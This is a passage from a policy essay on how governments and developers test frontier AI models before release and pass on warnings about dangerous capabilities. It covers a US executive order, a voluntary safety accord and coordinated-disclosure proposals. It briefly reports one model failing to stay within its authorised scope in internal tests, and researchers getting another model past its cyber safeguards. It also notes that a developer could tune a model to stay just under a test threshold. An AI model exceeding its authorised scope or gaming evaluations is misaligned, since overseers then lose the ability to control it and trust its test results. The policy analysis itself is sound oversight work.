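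An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* considers this too long because it exceeds an entire product cycle. If access began with the finished model, 90 days would have delayed the first customers in the example run from day 190 to day 250.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service adds that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that storing sensitive details about many models in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

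The order explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for developing or releasing a model. Whether it has worked that way in practice is disputed, partly because the administration has never published the framework. Officials finished it in early August, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it. Axios also reported that the framework states that it does not restrict open models after release. More than two months later, in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

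Conner made the fuller case against the scheme in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI launched the model broadly after the administration reportedly gave its approval in July. Conner argues that a company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's product can't treat the next request as voluntary, and that a president could use the secrecy to favour friends or punish enemies.

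Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also includes the administration's different account. A senior official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. The controls followed reports that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to perform cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things. Commerce lifted the controls after 19 days, when Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations.

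Conner's evidence shows that the government put pressure on companies, and OpenAI evidently felt it. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as hoping that such government access would not become "the long-term default". The evidence is weaker on what the framework itself requires, because both episodes began before officials had finished it. Conner also accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review.

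Keeping the benchmark secret is easier to defend than keeping the rules secret. A developer that knew the test items could train its model to stay just below the threshold, and an adversary could learn from them which attacks worry the government. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical detail should be classified but suggests adding a public screening rule based on compute or capability. A developer could then tell from its own plans whether to expect a review.

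The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. The NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The centres already work with the agencies and take no money from AI developers. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and the government would still make the final decisions. Adding an assessor takes time, which is a real drawback in a 30-day window, but the centres already have secure buildings and staff.

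### Which government tests first

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and quotes a senior American official who called this the policy for every new frontier model.

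The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* relayed a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had dropped the request. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

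The United States wanted to go first so that it could secure its own systems before partners received the models. This order protects one government but leaves the others less time to test. If AISI had to wait for a 30-day American review of the example model, it would start on day 190, when the first customers were already using the model, and would have 30 days before public release. Testing in parallel from day 160 would give it 60 days. A second team could also notice what the first had missed while the developer could still hold back the limited release.

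### Evaluators inside the company, and the Accord

Testers who wait for a finished model depend on the company to tell them it exists. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same.

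Evaluators embedded at a company could examine checkpoints as the company produces them and see when staff begin to use a model. They could also ask about a strange result the same day instead of sending a written question. However, working beside the company's staff every day may lead them to share the staff's assumptions, and the company controls their access to the building. To provide early warning, they would need a budget the company can't cut, access to models in internal use, and the right to report serious concerns to the authorities without the company's permission. An arrangement without these terms could still produce useful research, but a government shouldn't rely on it for a warning.

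The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes a different approach. Trump and six companies signed it on 29 September. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. At a meeting on 3 December, the administration and the companies set dates, which CNA (2026) lists:

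- **By 31 December 2026,** each company should form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It should also announce how it will introduce controls that monitor its models' alignment and keep them from reaching outside systems in unexpected ways.
- **By 31 January 2027,** it should have minimum standards for those controls in place, and aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

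The controls address the kind of failure behind the summer's breaches, and both dates fall before the example run begins on 1 March 2027. But none of these milestones sets a date for testing a particular model. An auditor could confirm that a company has a monitoring team and a written standard without running any dangerous-capability evaluations. The board committee could partly fill this gap by asking for the results from days 25, 50 and 75 before it lets staff use the model on day 160. The White House is considering whether to give the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

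## Passing on a warning and using the time it gives

A tester who finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model can rarely protect people from it without help. Software companies have to repair the flaws that the model can exploit, and health agencies and DNA manufacturers have to prepare for misuse in biology. They can't start until someone tells them what the tester found.

### Finders, a coordinator and defenders

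O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, designed a route for such warnings after interviewing 66 experts. It follows a practice from cybersecurity, in which a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before publishing. In the AI version, the developer's own test team, an outside evaluator or an independent researcher who finds a dangerous capability reports it to a coordinator, preferably a government office. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to defenders, such as government agencies, other AI companies, cloud providers and DNA manufacturers.

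A single coordinator gives a finder an obvious place to send a report. Without one, Wasil and colleagues warn, a junior official may receive a credible report and not know where to send it. A senior official may also dismiss it, especially if the danger is that a model is good at AI research, which doesn't sound like a security threat. O'Brien and colleagues would therefore set up a permanent working group for each field, led by an agency that already works in it. The coordinator would handle dangers that no agency naturally covers, such as a model that can copy itself to other computers.

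They estimate that the office would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. At the top of that range, each employee would handle about 67 reports a year. The annual budget would pay for just over three days of computing on the example run.

### What the warning contains

Suppose that on day 75 an unfinished copy of the example model finds and exploits previously unknown flaws in water pump controllers. The table shows what a warning might contain and who needs each part.

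| Fact | Entry for the example model | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Breaks into pump controllers without human help | Coordinator, cyber agency, makers of the controllers |
| Test | 3 successes in 10 attempts, 50 million tokens each, safeguards off | Coordinator, cyber agency |
| State of the model | Unfinished; probably more capable after post-training | Coordinator, cyber agency |
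| Access | 25 employees now; all staff on day 160, customers on day 190, the public on day 220 | Coordinator, cyber agency; the makers need only a date by which to act |
| Safeguards | Weights on an isolated network; filter for attack requests due by day 160 | Coordinator, cyber agency |
| Compute | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP so far | Coordinator |
| Technical details of each flaw | Location of the flaw and a working attack | Cyber agency and the maker of that controller |

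The coordinator can use the compute figure to decide which other models to check. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a government could order tests of other models trained on a similar scale, to find out whether the capability is already more widespread. The government could find those models through a registry of training runs.

They would leave out the model's architecture, datasets and training methods, because a thief could use them to build a competing system. Leaving them out of a warning seems right, since the maker of a pump controller doesn't need a description of the training data.

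Companies also worry that a regulator will use the report against them, or that a leak will damage their reputation. The law can discourage testing. If a model works out a nuclear secret from public information, the person who prompted it might face prosecution for receiving the secret. O'Brien and colleagues want the coordinator to settle such questions in advance, exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests and protect whistleblowers.

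Independent researchers who report a finding also need a reply. If the developer doesn't say how long it will take to respond, a frustrated researcher may publish the finding, which would alert attackers at the same time as defenders.

### How fast it should travel

O'Brien and colleagues recommend fixed deadlines for reporting and cite two American precedents. A 2022 law gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident, while federal agencies have one hour.

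Delays add up as a warning passes from one organisation to another. Suppose the example developer takes 5 days to confirm a result and its lawyers take 7 to approve the report, then the coordinator takes 2 days and the cyber agency takes 7 to repeat the test. The makers of the controllers hear about the problem after 21 days. That leaves them 124 days before public release if the result came on day 75, but only 24 if it came from the final tests on day 175. In the later case, a 72-hour limit on the developer's confirmation and legal approval combined would give them 33 days.

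American intelligence agencies faced a similar problem with urgent messages to the White House. Hastings-Woodhouse describes the CRITIC system, which began in 1959 and cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. According to a 1979 description, any official could write an alert, which the NSA then sent to every recipient at once, ahead of less urgent messages.

Wasil and colleagues would reserve the fastest response for an emergency, such as a model that is rapidly accelerating AI research. Within 48 hours, the government would halt the model's development, secure its weights and bring together AI and security experts. For ordinary reports, O'Brien and colleagues propose a scale like the one CISA uses for software flaws, which ranges from tracking a problem to acting on it immediately. Each level needs a numerical definition, because one official may take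 "high" to mean ten expected deaths and another may take it to mean a thousand. Minor reports are also worth keeping. Several of the experts interviewed warned that a system built to react to sudden jumps could miss a danger that grows in small steps.

### The channels that exist

AI companies can warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement that its members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and "capabilities of concern", meaning those that could cause large-scale harm. The six companies taking part are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve their tests or safeguards.

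The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update, reports that members have shared the information the agreement covers. But its examples are security flaws, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. An outsider can't tell from this whether any company has used the channel to warn the others about a dangerous new ability. The agreement also doesn't include xAI or any Chinese developer. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments.

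State laws have created faster channels for reporting safety incidents. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's limit is 72 hours. But a high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation is not in itself an incident under these laws, so the deadlines don't apply to it. In California, the result might reach the state only in the next quarterly summary of risks from internal use.

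The Frontier Model Forum considers voluntary channels better for such early signals, arguing that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a legal duty to report. The concern is reasonable, but the Forum's members also have an interest in keeping reporting duties narrow. If a government relied entirely on voluntary sharing, the companies whose information it most needed would share the least.

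American and British testers learn about some capabilities directly, through their agreements with developers and, in the United States, Executive Order 14409. These arrangements are also voluntary, and Congress has not created the coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues proposed. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (July 2026) was still arguing for an "AI threat fusion center", the American government's term for an office that combines information from several agencies.

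Employees may notice things that formal tests miss. Wasil and colleagues suggest that officials interview researchers at the three to five leading developers, perhaps every month, about the most worrying abilities they have seen. They also want a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a hypothetical government AI project, proposes a channel for staff who disagree with a safety decision. A representative would argue their case so that they could stay anonymous, and the project would have to record and resolve the disagreement.

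### Where lead time comes from

Pilz, Heim and Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why the developers that spend the most on computing usually reach a new capability first. Better chips and methods make an existing capability cheaper, so more developers can afford it, but they also let the biggest spenders train more capable models and stay ahead. Defenders can therefore use tests of the largest models to learn what many other developers will be able to build later. The biggest spenders' lead may shrink if extra compute starts to bring smaller gains.

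Some of the earlier figures give a rough idea of how quickly the cost falls. If methods become three times as efficient each year and the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of about 4.2 a year. If the example model cost $240 million, an equally capable one would cost about $58 million a year later and $14 million after two years. The cost would fall tenfold in about 19 months.

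In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner (2025) calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She doubts governments can indefinitely stop a capability from spreading and wants them to use the buffer to strengthen society's defences.

For open-weight models, the buffer is much shorter than 19 months. Epoch AI puts their average lag behind the best closed models at about four months, and AISI puts it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Wealthy developers copy capabilities while doing so is still expensive. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues illustrated their proposal with two scenarios, in which others caught up after 6 to 12 months in biology and after a year in cyberattacks. The one-year lag in the cyber scenario was too long by the recent measurements.

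The next table adds these lags to the schedule for the example run, counting four months as 122 days and seven as 213.

| Warning | Days until public release | Days until an open-weight equivalent, with a 4-month lag | With a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice filed 30 days before training | 250 | 372 | 463 |
| Worrying result on day 50 | 170 | 292 | 383 |
| Final tests on day 175 | 45 | 167 | 258 |

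**Patching software** can just about fit into the shortest of these periods. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days to fix them. Customers then have to install the fix. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Together, these steps take 145 days, so a warning from the final tests would leave 22 days before an open-weight equivalent appeared, with half the flaws still unfixed. Old industrial equipment, which owners may be unable to switch off for an update, would take longer.

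**Preparing a health service** takes longer. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations counts 326 days from the publication of the COVID-19 virus's genetic sequence to the first authorised vaccine, and aims to reduce this to 100. But a warning that a model could help somebody make a virus doesn't identify the virus, so work on a specific vaccine can't begin. A health service could instead buy protective equipment, improve its detection of unusual infections and rehearse its response. DNA manufacturers could improve their screening of orders. If this work took a year, only the notice filed before training would leave enough time under a four-month lag, and that notice may contain nothing about biology.

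The average lag is also a poor guide to any particular case. The lag disappears if somebody steals the weights, and distilling a model already on sale can shorten it. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, the three companies use the Frontier Model Forum to share information about unauthorized distillation attempts. Their motive is partly commercial, but each copy they prevent also gives defenders more time.

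O'Brien and colleagues write that lead time is protected if attackers either don't know the capability exists or can't get a model that has it. A public warning reveals that the capability exists, so lead time then depends on attackers being unable to get such a model.

### Public warnings in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's first two warnings in the table, from *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* and *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, were forecasts about future models. The other three cases concern models that already existed. Reuters relayed the last one from a Wall Street Journal report. Lead time here is the time from the public warning to the first release of a model it applied to.

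| Public warning | Signal | Lead time | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on biology, 18 June 2025 | Forecast that coming models would reach its High level | 29 days, to ChatGPT agent on 17 July | Treated the agent as High as a precaution and added safeguards |
| OpenAI on cyber, 10 December 2025 | Rapidly rising scores on hacking exercises | 57 days, to GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 | Treated the model as High as a precaution; set up a scheme giving trusted defenders more access |
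| Anthropic on Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The finished model's ability to find and exploit software flaws | None for the first partners | Limited access to selected organisations, which used the model to find flaws in their own software |
| OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra, 7 August 2026 | Could not rule out the Critical cyber level | 27 days, to the first rollout on 3 September | Paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls; restricted the full cyber abilities to a small group |
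| GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September 2026 | Did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Came before a release planned for October | Shelved the release |

Reports on compute or training data played no visible part in any of these cases. The public evidence consists of the developers' own forecasts and test results. Notices to the European Commission are largely confidential, so a compute report could have helped officials prepare without outsiders knowing. But there is no public evidence that the two earliest kinds of information have yet led to a warning about a specific danger.

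The forecast about cyberattacks gave the longest lead time. OpenAI based it on a rise in scores on its hacking exercises, from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. It announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach the High level. If OpenAI had waited until it classified Astra on 1 September, the public would have had two days' notice instead of 27.

Selected outsiders can learn of a danger before the public does. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026, before Anthropic announced the model. The announcement then gave the partners a head start over attackers, since the public couldn't use the model. That head start was short, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, tested the same month, completed AISI's simulated network attack as often as the first version of Mythos Preview had. One company's restricted release can provide lead time only until a competitor releases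 a similarly capable model.

The biology warning may have been a false alarm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, from the same summer, also found no significant benefit on its main measure, but it did not establish what ChatGPT agent could do. Treating the model as High was a modest burden because it mainly meant adding safeguards.

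### Do warnings help or harm?

A warning could speed up rivals by showing them that a capability is possible and worth pursuing. Leaving training methods out of a report helps only partly, because knowing that something works is itself useful to rivals. A confidential warning is better because defenders can begin repairs while competitors know nothing, and the developer can publish later. GPT-5.5's quick arrival is poor evidence that Anthropic's announcement sped up a rival, since a frontier model takes months to build and OpenAI must have started long before April.

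A warning can also be good advertising, because a company that says its model is too dangerous to release is also saying that the model is very powerful. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asks what the companies stand to gain, and notes that they also want to shape how governments control AI. Their motives are hard to establish, but outsiders can check whether a warning is accurate and what it costs the company. AISI's tests supported Anthropic's account of what Mythos Preview could do. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up or postponed the revenue from a finished product, which would be an expensive way to advertise. Readers had more reason to be sceptical of the June 2025 biology forecast, which cost much less to make and had no comparable outside confirmation.

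Finally, officials may receive a good warning and do nothing. They may not understand it, may have heard too many false alarms or may lack the staff to respond. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a duty to report doesn't create the capacity to act on reports, and recommends building both together. In the cases in the table, most of the visible response came from developers, who control access to their models but can't patch a hospital's computers.

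Wasil and colleagues expect that the government might have only days or weeks to act in an emergency, so they want it to agree on triggers and responses beforehand. For the example model, the rule could be that if two independent teams get it to break into pump controllers, the cyber agency contacts every maker of those controllers within 72 hours and water companies disconnect the most exposed equipment from the internet. A written plan would name the people to call and their deputies. Regular drills would test whether those people answer, whether the makers can identify their customers and whether a water company can run its pumps by hand.
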